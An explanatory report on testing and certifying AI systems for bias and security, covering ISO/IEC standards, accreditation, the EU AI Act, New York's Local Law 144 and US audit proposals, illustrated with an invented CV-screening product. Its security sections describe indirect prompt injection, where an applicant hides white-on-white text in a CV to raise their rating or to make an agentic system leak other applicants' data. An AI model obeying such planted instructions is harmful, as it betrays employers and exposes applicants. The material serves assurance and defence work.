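# Testing and certifying AI systems for bias and security vulnerabilities against industry standards

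## How standards, tests, certificates and accreditation fit together

An AI system that helps decide who gets a job or a loan can treat some groups worse than others, and an attacker may be able to manipulate it. Buyers and regulators who want assurance on both points can use an arrangement that already covers electrical goods, laboratories and factories. Someone publishes requirements, an assessor checks a product or an organisation against them, and an independent body issues a certificate if the check succeeds. The checking is called conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary of the field, defines as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object may be a product, service, process, set of data, claim, person or organisation, and the assessment may show that it does not fulfil the requirements.

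A standard is a published document of agreed requirements or methods. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires it. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are non-governmental bodies in Geneva that publish many technical standards jointly.

The CV-screening system is an invented example product. Its vendor sells it to employers, and it uses a language model to read CVs and recommend whom to interview.

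### Bias and security vulnerabilities

Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats people or groups. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men with comparable qualifications apply for similar jobs, and the CV-screening system recommends 200 of the women and 300 of the men. The selection rates are 20% and 30%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so the women's is 0.67. Whether a difference is unwanted depends on the use and on the law. For example, a system that prefers licensed nurses for nursing posts also treats two groups differently, but that difference is generally accepted.

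A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to make a system leak information, fail or act against the interests of its owner or users. One example is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes. A job applicant might add a line to a CV in white text on a white background, telling the model to rate this candidate above all others. The recruiter can't see the line, but the model reads it and may follow it.

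Testing for bias and security together has practical advantages. Either defect may not be visible in the program code, so testers look for both by feeding the system inputs and watching its behaviour. Both can come from data. A model trained on past hiring decisions can learn to prefer men, and someone who tampers with the training material can plant a weakness in it. If the vendor replaces the language model with a newer version, earlier bias and security results both become doubtful. Fixing one problem can also worsen the other. A filter that rejects CVs with odd formatting, added to stop hidden instructions, could reject more applicants who use assistive software or foreign templates, and only a team that runs both sets of tests would notice.

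The methods differ, though, because bias mostly shows up across groups of people. One rejected woman is little evidence of bias, so the tester needs statistics on many applicants who resemble the real ones. In a security test, an attacker chooses the input. If 999 of 1,000 hidden instructions fail, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) is only 0.1%, but an applicant who learns which one works will use it and can share it with others. A security assessor therefore needs capable attackers more than a representative sample. The usual method is red teaming, structured testing in which people or programs play the attacker. Security results can also go out of date even if the system doesn't change, because attackers learn new techniques.

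### Five activities and three kinds of assessor

Testing means determining one or more characteristics of a product or system by a set procedure. A laboratory might measure the temperature of a hair dryer's air after ten minutes, or the CV-screening system's impact ratio across 2,000 CVs. The result becomes a pass or a fail only when someone compares it with a requirement.

Inspection means examining an object and determining whether it conforms, if necessary by professional judgement. An inspector might judge whether the dryer's cable is sound, or whether recruiters who use the CV-screening system can in practice see and overrule its recommendations. In an audit, the assessor gathers information and objectively evaluates how far an object meets requirements set beforehand. Products, processes and management systems can all be audited. For example, an auditor might ask whether the vendor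 has a rule for retesting after each update, then look for the test records from the latest update. People use "AI audit" for all of this and more, and what they call a bias audit is often a test.

Certification and accreditation are statements that follow from such work. ISO/IEC defines certification as a third party's attestation about any object other than an assessor, and accreditation as a third party's attestation that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. The vendor of the CV-screening system can therefore hold a certificate for it, while the laboratory or certification body holds the accreditation. Buyers tend to overlook ISO/IEC's caution that a statement of conformity conveys assurance but is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

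The value of an attestation depends a good deal on who makes it. A first party provides the object being assessed or is itself that object, so a vendor that tests its own system is a first party, and the statement it then issues is called a declaration. A second party has a user's interest in the object, like an employer that tries out the CV-screening system before buying it. ISO/IEC also count consumer organisations and regulators that enforce product law on the public's behalf as second parties. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

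An outside consultancy's assessment is still first-party if the consultancy acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control. Even an independent assessor might not be impartial, because ISO/IEC treat the two properties separately. They define independence as freedom from another's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An assessor with no ownership ties to the vendor might still be less objective if it hopes to sell the vendor advice next year.

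### The chain from standard to certificate

A standards body first writes the requirements, but it does not check whether anyone meets them. ISO, for example, does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. "ISO-certified" can only mean that another organisation assessed the holder against an ISO standard, so it is useful to ask which organisation and which standard.

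Requirements leave much open, so a scheme owner sets the rules for applying them. ISO/IEC define a scheme as a set of rules and procedures that describes the objects to be assessed, identifies the requirements and provides the method of assessment. A scheme for hair dryers might specify how many samples go to the laboratory and how often someone visits the factory. A scheme for the CV-screening system would have to specify which occupations and languages the tests cover, how many attacks the red team attempts, and which changes call for a new test. The owner can be a public authority, a trade association or a group of certification bodies. It can also be a single certification body, which then judges by its own rules, so a buyer has more reason to read them.

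Laboratories, inspectors and auditors then gather the evidence, and a certification body uses it to decide whether to issue a certificate. ISO/IEC split this last step into review, decision and attestation. The review matters because a correctly run test may not measure the right thing. If a laboratory ran a sound bias test on English CVs but the certificate is also to cover French ones, the reviewer should notice the gap. Any requirement that the assessor finds unmet is called a nonconformity. If the decision is favourable, the certification body issues the certificate for a stated scope. It then repeats some of the checks at intervals to keep the certificate valid, a process called surveillance.

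The next link is the accreditation body, normally a national one such as UKAS in the United Kingdom. It assesses the certification body or laboratory but does not retest the hair dryer or the CV-screening system.

Every assessor in the chain has a standard of its own to meet. CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, writes these standards, and most of their numbers begin with 17.

| Standard | What it governs | Its place in the example |
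|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratories that test | The laboratory that measures the impact ratio and the attack success rate |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | A certifier of the way the vendor runs its AI work |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | A certifier of the CV-screening system itself |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | The national body that accredits the laboratory and the certifiers |

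A new edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, appeared on 27 March 2026. Inspection bodies have three years to move to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. ISO/IEC 17065 is also being revised. DIN's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the German edition of the final draft, was open for public comment until 28 October 2026.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI conformity assessment from the European standards bodies, arranges the same chain in five levels. Accreditation bodies and ISO/IEC 17011 are at level 1, and the object under assessment and the requirements it must meet are at level 5. The levels help show who must follow a given standard. The vendor must meet the requirements at level 5, while the assessor must follow the level 4 rules on how to assess a particular kind of object. A vendor that advertised its software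 as "certified to ISO/IEC 17025" would be citing a standard for laboratories, not software.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 17065 to bodies that certify products. The certificates that large AI companies now display are for management systems, so they cover how a company runs its processes and not how its products perform. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank, explains that ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for AI, that private certification bodies audit companies against it, and that UKAS accredited the first such body under its own scheme in January 2026. Bologa also notes that the certificate does not guarantee that a company's model is free from bias. For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, CEN-CENELEC identify ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred basis for third-party assessment. An employer who wants to know how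 the CV-screening system treats applicants needs evidence about that product, even if its vendor holds a management system certificate.

European law connects to this system through harmonised standards and notified bodies. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once a harmonised standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. A notified body is an assessor that a member state has designated to carry out assessments required by law.

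Outside such legal requirements, accreditation is usually voluntary. ISO says that it is not compulsory and that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable. But a buyer who relies on an unaccredited body has no independent confirmation that the certifier is competent, and that is hard to replace in a field as new as AI testing.

### Acceptance abroad

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another so that customers in Tokyo or Toronto can accept a Manchester vendor's certificate. *The accreditation network*, from the Swiss government's SECO, describes how teams of experts from the regional groups examine each member's competence, independence and compliance with the standard. Members that pass recognise one another's work. According to UKAS, other signatories to the recognition agreement accept reports and certificates from the bodies it accredits as technically equivalent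 to those issued under their own accreditation.

The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) used to run the worldwide recognition arrangement for certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the one for laboratories. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, or Global ACI, replaced both organisations on 1 January 2026 and runs a single arrangement. IAF promised in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026) that existing accreditations would stay valid and that peer evaluation against ISO/IEC 17011 would continue. NATA's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators from Global ACI's chair, says IAF and ILAC marks are expected to remain in use until 1 January 2029 or later.

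The same letter offers a model clause for contracts and regulations, which requires certificates from bodies whose accreditation comes from a signatory "for the relevant standard and scope". That wording matters because a certifier accredited for information security may not be accredited for AI. Recognition lets the customer in Tokyo trust that a competent body did the assessment, but a test designed around British discrimination law still does not show compliance with Japanese law.

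### Where AI strains the model

Ordinary product certification relies on testing samples. A laboratory tests a few hair dryers, for example, and the certifier checks that the factory keeps making them the same way, so the results apply to the rest of the production run. Software should make this easier because every copy is identical, but AI presents other difficulties.

The CV-screening system may recommend a candidate on one run and pass over the same candidate on the next, because language models commonly choose their words partly at random. If it recommends a CV in 14 runs out of 20, a single trial would mislead the tester either way. The laboratory therefore has to repeat its trials and report rates, and the scheme has to set an acceptable rate.

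An AI system's behaviour also depends on data, both the data it was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. Results from testing on nurses' job applications in one city may not hold for engineers' applications in another. Ordinary repairs cannot always fix a fault in the training data. Under the AI Act text that CEN-CENELEC reproduce, a provider whose system fails the training data requirement must retrain the system before applying for a new assessment.

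AI systems also change often. A hair dryer model may stay on sale unchanged for years, but the vendor of the CV-screening system may rewrite its instructions to the language model every month, and the model's supplier may update the model on its own schedule. After each change, the version that the laboratory tested is no longer in use.

The measures are also immature. Unlike temperature, which has an agreed unit and calibrated instruments, fairness has several competing measures, and an attack success rate depends on how good the attackers were. CEN-CENELEC lists differing definitions of basic terms among the gaps it found, so two assessors could test for the same named property in good faith and measure different things.

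Regulators have already faced part of this problem with medical software. CEN-CENELEC reports that, under the EU's earlier medical device rules, notified bodies expected manufacturers of software devices to submit their full quality system for assessment, reasoning that software can't be tested exhaustively. The present rules dropped that obligation, but CEN-CENELEC knew of no software manufacturer that had returned to a route based on examining a specimen and controlling production. The argument is stronger for a language model, because its possible inputs include anything a person can write. This is a good reason to audit the vendor's processes as well as test the product. Testing is still necessary because a vendor can follow an orderly procedure for every update and still ship a system with an impact ratio of 0.67.

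## Deciding what the certificate covers and whether the law requires an outside assessor

Before anyone chooses a standard or runs a test, the vendor and the assessor have to agree on what the certificate covers. One company could hold separate certificates for its processes, a model, a finished product and an agent, and a buyer would learn something different from each. The vendor also has to find out whether the law lets it assess itself.

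### Processes, models, systems and agents

In July 2026, Suprema, a South Korean maker of access-control equipment, announced that its AI processes had been certified against ISO/IEC 42001. According to *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026), an accredited third party examined the company's policies, accountability structures, risk controls and oversight practices. The certificate covers the AI used across the BioStation and BioEntry series and the BioStar platform. A buyer can conclude that Suprema has assigned responsibility for its AI and that an outsider has looked at the controls. But the certificate is for a management system, which is easy to miss because the scope names products. The buyer still doesn't know how often a reader wrongly turns women away, or whether a photograph would fool it.

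Such a certificate also does not settle the legal question in Europe. The European Commission says the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system the AI Act requires, and it has asked for a separate standard.

A certificate for a model would cover the trained model before anyone builds a product around it. For example, an assessor could report how often the language model inside the CV-screening system followed instructions hidden in a fixed set of documents. That would help a vendor choose between models, but it would be weak evidence about the finished product. The vendor adds its own instructions, a cut-off score and a program that extracts text from CVs, and any of these can introduce or remove bias. An assessor also couldn't measure a selection rate for the model alone, because it doesn't select candidates until someone gives it that task.

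An employer usually needs a certificate for the complete system in a stated use, which means the model and everything the vendor has built around it, tested on the kind of people it will affect. The certificate does not cover other uses or an employer's departures from the instructions. The AI Act also separates the responsibilities of the provider, here the vendor, from those of the deployer, here the employer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, and a deployer as whoever uses a system under its own authority.

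An agent takes actions through tools such as an email account or a calendar. Suppose the vendor lets the CV-screening system write to applicants and book interviews. A hidden instruction, which previously could only improve a candidate's chances, might now make the system email another applicant's details to a stranger. The certificate therefore has to list the tools, the permissions on each and the actions that need a person's approval. If the employer later connects a payroll database, the system with that connection is untested. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, classes agentic AI separately from other generative systems when it sets out what an assessor is competent to assess.

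### A scope statement for the CV-screening system

Suppose the vendor sells the CV-screening system to employers in the EU and New York City, and wants a certificate for the whole system. The certificate's scope statement might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.2, including its instructions to the model, text extractor and cut-off score |
| Underlying model | One dated version of the supplier's language model, at a fixed randomness setting |
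| Intended use | Recommending whom to interview for nursing, engineering and office posts, from CVs in English or French; a recruiter decides |
| Affected groups | Applicants, compared by sex, ethnic group, age band and disability |
| Data it may see | The CV and the job description; no photographs, social media or notes on earlier applications |
| Attackers considered | Applicants, and people who write CVs for them, who control the whole file and can submit it repeatedly |
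| Exclusions | Promotion and dismissal, video interviews, other languages, automatic rejection, attacks by the vendor's staff, break-ins at the model's supplier |

The version and model entries let an employer check that it is buying the system the laboratory tested. An entry of "the latest version" would not allow this check, because it could refer to a different system next month.

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials. A vendor that advertises the system for "every role in your company" has therefore stated a wider purpose than the one in the table. The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. It is quite predictable that a recruiter with 900 applications will read only the recommended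 ones, which in effect rejects everyone else automatically. I expect a careful assessor to question the exclusion of automatic rejection.

The list of affected groups determines what data the tests need, and some of it is sensitive. Under the amended Act, a provider may, as an exception, process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. It may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and it must not let other parties access the data. An outside laboratory may therefore have to run its tests on the vendor's premises and take away only group totals.

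The entry on attackers determines what the red team may do. An applicant who can submit a CV repeatedly can try many wordings until one works, so the red team should be allowed to do the same.

### How a narrow scope can mislead

Suppose the vendor had limited the scope to nursing posts, and the laboratory found that the system recommended 28% of the women and 30% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.93. For engineering posts, which nobody tested, it recommends 15% of the women and 30% of the men, a ratio of 0.50. The nursing certificate would be accurate, but an engineering firm that saw only "independently certified for bias" on the vendor's website would be misled.

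Security scopes can go wrong in the same way. A scope that covers only outsiders trying to break into the vendor's servers leaves out applicants, who have the strongest motive and can submit text to the model without breaking into anything. A red team could then report an attack success rate of zero without having tested any attacks through CVs.

The widest possible scope would require tests in every occupation and language, so an assessor on a fixed budget could run fewer tests for each. It is more useful for the certification body to print the exclusions on the certificate, and for the employer to compare them with its own plans before it signs.

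### Assessment routes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, but most providers carry out the assessment themselves. AI can be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and biometrics. The CV-screening system falls under employment. A provider can document a case that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk, but this exception does not cover systems that profile people, and evaluating applicants from their CVs almost certainly counts as profiling.

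| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, including employment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
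| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |

The provider's own assessment is called internal control. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Finally, it checks that the design and development process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation. The Act offers no other procedure for the CV-screening system. Article 43, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, assigns these uses to internal control, which "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body".

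The vendor couldn't choose a notified body's assessment under the Act either. Member states designate notified bodies by category, and within Annex III the European Union has created categories only for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. The vendor can still buy a voluntary certificate from an ordinary certification body, but it must also carry out internal control. The CE marking an employer sees on the CV-screening system in 2028 will therefore be the vendor's own statement of conformity.

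Biometric systems are the only systems in Annex III that may need an outside assessor, called a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that a provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, which bring a presumption of conformity, or common specifications, which the Commission adopts. The provider needs a notified body if neither is available or if it has applied them only in part. Providers can normally pick any notified body, but if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules for products on sale, takes on that role.

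For products under Section A of Annex I, the AI requirements become part of the assessment that the product law already requires. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards. The amendments keep that option only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. They also clarify that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require an outside assessor.

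Both dates in the table are postponements. The requirements for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation attributes the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The National Law Review lists employment among the uses postponed to December 2027.

A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The vendor of the CV-screening system could therefore launch in November 2027 and stay outside the requirements as long as it made no significant design changes. This exemption might not last long for a product that changes every month, since replacing the language model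 would probably count as a significant change.

### A self-certification that fell short of legal conformity

A published trial gives some idea of what self-assessment is like in practice. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a facial emotion recognition system from RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes course according to the viewer's expression. They used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a detailed questionnaire on six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

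An earlier attempt had failed and nobody was maintaining the original software, so the team rebuilt the model to be able to fix it. A risk analysis rated reliability, fairness and other dimensions as medium risk, but the team only had time to assess reliability and fairness. They then tested the rebuilt model, improved the data and the design, and went through the questionnaire again.

The tests revealed a problem that the documentation did not show. The rebuilt model gave nearly equal probabilities to all four emotions, even when it chose the right one. It was right in about 54% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, but its average confidence, the probability it gave to its chosen answer, was only about 27%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options. The training images also had no record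 of gender, race or age, so the researchers had to estimate these with another program before they could analyse fairness.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not measurable | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Accuracy for people over 70 | Not measurable | 45.6% |

The improved model passed a 60% accuracy threshold, and Autischer and colleagues concluded that it satisfied the catalogue on both dimensions. I would read the gains with some caution. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so part of the difference may be due to the data. Confidence now exceeds accuracy by about ten points, which suggests the model is overconfident, though the assessment counts the higher confidence as an improvement.

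The result for people over 70 is more troubling, at over 22 points below the figure for younger groups. The researchers accepted it because they could find no more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They say other uses would require a fix before certification. Accepting the gap may be reasonable for an art installation, but it shows how much discretion self-assessors have when they set both the scope and the acceptable limits.

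The researchers say that none of this amounted to legal conformity. The harmonised standards were unfinished, and the catalogue is not one of them. Their exercise also did not follow the Act's assessment procedure, which ends in an EU declaration of conformity. A provider would also need a quality management system and monitoring after sale. Because emotion recognition belongs to the biometric category, the provider would need a notified body if there were no harmonised standards or common specifications, however good its own assessment was. The Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes.

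Still, the catalogue was useful for development. Using it, the researchers found a reliability problem that was not visible in the accuracy figures. The vendor of the CV-screening system could use a similar exercise to prepare for internal control.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires outside audits of some hiring software. An employer or employment agency may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of it within the previous year, so continued use requires an audit every year. The vendor can commission the audit and share the results with its customers, but each employer remains responsible for making sure that a valid audit exists and must publish a summary of the results.

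Under the city's rules, an independent auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything the audit covers. The rules exclude anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. They do not require accreditation, so they largely leave it to the employer to judge the auditor's competence.

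Whether the law covers the CV-screening system depends on how the employer uses it. The law applies to tools that substantially assist or replace discretionary decisions. Under the rules, a tool does this only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion, or overrides conclusions that people reached by other means. Two employers using the same software could therefore have different audit obligations. General-purpose tools can also be covered. Narayanan's doctoral thesis on hiring tools, *Designing for Ethical AI* (2025), points out that software for building models automatically has to comply once an employer applies it to employment decisions.

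The audit covers bias by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. It also does not cover security, so a New York employer could meet its legal duty without knowing whether hidden instructions in CVs can affect its system.

### Federal proposals in the United States

Two texts from 2026 would require outside audits under federal law, though for a very different kind of risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft on 4 June to collect comments before introducing a bill.

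That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would require audits of large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, each would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The developer would have to give the verifier access to its unredacted records, staff and systems, and the verifier would report to the Center's director.

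The draft sets no single standard for these audits. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the director would decide whether they were adequate. This would let methods keep up with the technology, but two verifiers could examine similar models and reach conclusions that are hard to compare. The test also requires judgement, since a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. However, the director would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified fell short, which gives verifiers a strong reason to be careful.

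Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a model that evades control. This definition does not cover hiring bias. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the draft also does not directly cover most companies that merely use AI.

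The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft, reached the House in July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, is dated 23 July, includes independent audits and scales its requirements to the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It imposes no duties unless it is enacted. If Congress enacted either the draft or the bill, the vendor of the CV-screening system would probably still not need an auditor. The supplier of its language model might, but that auditor would look for catastrophic risks and would have no reason to measure how the model treats job applicants.

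## Choosing standards and turning them into pass or fail criteria

Once the vendor and the assessor have agreed on the scope, they need requirements to assess against. The main standards available in December 2026 set rules for how a company runs its AI work, list security duties, describe ways to measure bias or explain how to plan a test. None of them sets a minimum impact ratio or a maximum attack success rate. A scheme for the CV-screening system therefore has to combine several standards and set its own pass marks.

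In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain that "shall" in a standard marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An assessor can record a nonconformity against a "shall" but not against a "should".

The letters in a document's name also show its status. A technical report (TR) contains information but no requirements. A technical specification (TS) can contain requirements, but standards bodies publish one when the subject is still developing or they lack the agreement needed for a full standard. EN marks a European standard, and prEN marks a draft of one.

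| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 | Requirements or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system for AI | Published in 2023 | Requirements for the organisation |
| EN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | Published in July 2026, harmonised since October | Requirements for the organisation, with guidance |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security of AI models and systems | Published in December 2025 | Requirements and recommendations |
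| ETSI TS 104 216 | Assessing conformance with EN 304 223 | Companion to EN 304 223, which cites it without a version or date | Guidance for assessors |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI | Draft, at public enquiry from May 2026 | Draft requirements |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Sources and measurement of bias | Published in 2021 | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treatment of unwanted bias | Published in 2024 | Recommended methods |
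| prEN 18283 | Management of bias | Draft, at public comment from October 2026 | Draft requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Testing of AI systems | Published in 2025 | Test methods, no pass marks |
| Further parts of ISO/IEC 42119 | Red teaming, text-generating systems and other topics | In preparation | Test methods |

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, reports that as of July 2026 the international AI committee had published 44 standards and was preparing 48 more, while its European counterpart had published 18 and was preparing 35 more.

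### Standards for the organisation

An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 assesses how the vendor manages its AI, not the product itself. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that carry out these audits.

The European committee wrote EN 18286 for the AI Act because ISO/IEC 42001 does not fully match the law. The EU's AI Office indicated this in May 2024, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system at organisations in any sector that provide AI systems.

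The vendor of the CV-screening system could use EN 18286 for the first step of internal control. Customers outside Europe would probably be more familiar with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### Security standards

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and related technology, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, on 8 December 2025. The standard contains 13 principles in five phases of a system's life. The design phase covers staff training, secure design, threat analysis and human responsibility. The development phase covers the protection of assets and infrastructure, the supply chain, documentation and testing. The deployment phase has one principle, on informing users, the maintenance phase has two, on updates and monitoring, and the final phase has one, on the disposal of data and models.

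Principle 9, on testing, is the most useful for an assessor, though it requires less than its title suggests. Developers "shall" ensure that everything they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. System operators, the organisations that deploy a system in their own infrastructure, "shall" also test it before deployment, with the developer's support. An employer that runs the CV-screening system on its own servers would therefore also have to test it.

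The rest of Principle 9 consists of recommendations. Developers and operators should use independent testers with relevant skills, and developers should share the findings with operators. Developers should also check that outputs don't let operators or users reconstruct secret parts of the model or its training data, or gain unintended influence over the system. A vendor could therefore meet the mandatory part with a short test run by its own programmers, without showing the results to anyone outside the company. No provision sets how many attacks the test must include or what result the system must achieve.

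ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on evaluating a system against these provisions. This should help different assessors ask for similar evidence, but a scheme that relies on the document should name the edition it uses.

CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, covers testing in more detail. Its clause on verification covers tampering with training data, adversarial inputs, theft of confidential information, red teaming and acceptance criteria. It also requires testers to consider what the attacker knows. This matters for the CV-screening system because an applicant who has read the vendor's instructions to the model can write a better hidden instruction than one who is guessing. The draft classes text hidden in a document as indirect prompt injection, since the instruction arrives through data and not from the person operating the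 system.

The draft standard is intended to provide objective criteria for judging whether a security measure is adequate, but it leaves the provider some discretion to use another measure when a technique is not reasonably attainable, with a justification in the technical documentation. The draft also excludes conventional cybersecurity, so an assessor would need a different standard to cover a break-in at the vendor's servers.

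### Bias standards

ISO/IEC TR 24027 helps a tester decide where to look for bias. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), covers bias in data and human sources of bias, such as automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily). The report also describes techniques for measuring bias. Singapore Standards eShop's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026) lists a national edition that covers every phase of a system's life. Because ISO/IEC TR 24027 is a technical report, it contains no requirements to conform to.

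ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers ways to reduce unwanted bias in classification (sorting cases into categories) and regression (predicting numbers). Recommending or not recommending an applicant is a classification, so the document fits the CV-screening system's main task. It would fit less well if the vendor added written assessments of each applicant. *Standardised bias?*, an article on standards bodies and the AI Act, describes TS 12791 as a technical recommendation or specification, not a standard.

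The draft prEN 18283 would give an assessor much more to check. According to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, a provider would first list the groups that the system might disadvantage, starting with the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, it would select a measure and explain the choice, and set its tolerances before any test. The results would go into a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. Article 21 includes religion and sexual orientation, so the vendor of the CV-screening system would have to explain why its scope statement covers only sex, ethnic group, age and disability.

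The provider would still have a lot of freedom. According to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the draft includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". A vendor that accepts an impact ratio of 0.65 and records a reason might therefore satisfy the draft's procedure.

Napolitano notes that testing is mandatory for the data and the output but only recommended for real-world outcomes. For the CV-screening system, the mandatory tests would cover the system's recommendations but would not detect whether recruiters ignored those recommendations more often when the applicant was a woman.

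### Test methods

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 applies general software-testing practice to AI. A laboratory could use it to plan its tests and document the results so that another laboratory could repeat them. The parts most needed for testing the CV-screening system, on red teaming and on text-generating systems, are still planned, so until they appear a scheme has to describe its own procedure for both.

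The Luxembourg list also includes two drafts on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. ISO/IEC 42007 is meant to give guidance on developing them, and prEN 18285 is meant to provide a European framework for AI conformity assessment. Private standards such as AIUC-1, which covers AI agents, and specifications such as ETSI TS 104 008, which covers continuous assessment, also address how an assessor keeps a result up to date.

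### How a standard gains its presumption of conformity

A European standard brings no legal benefit under the AI Act until the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission first sends the standards bodies a request that names the legal provisions to cover. For the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC accepted the request and gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its experts write a draft with an annex that links each clause to a provision of the law. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft in a public enquiry, and they normally vote again on the final text.

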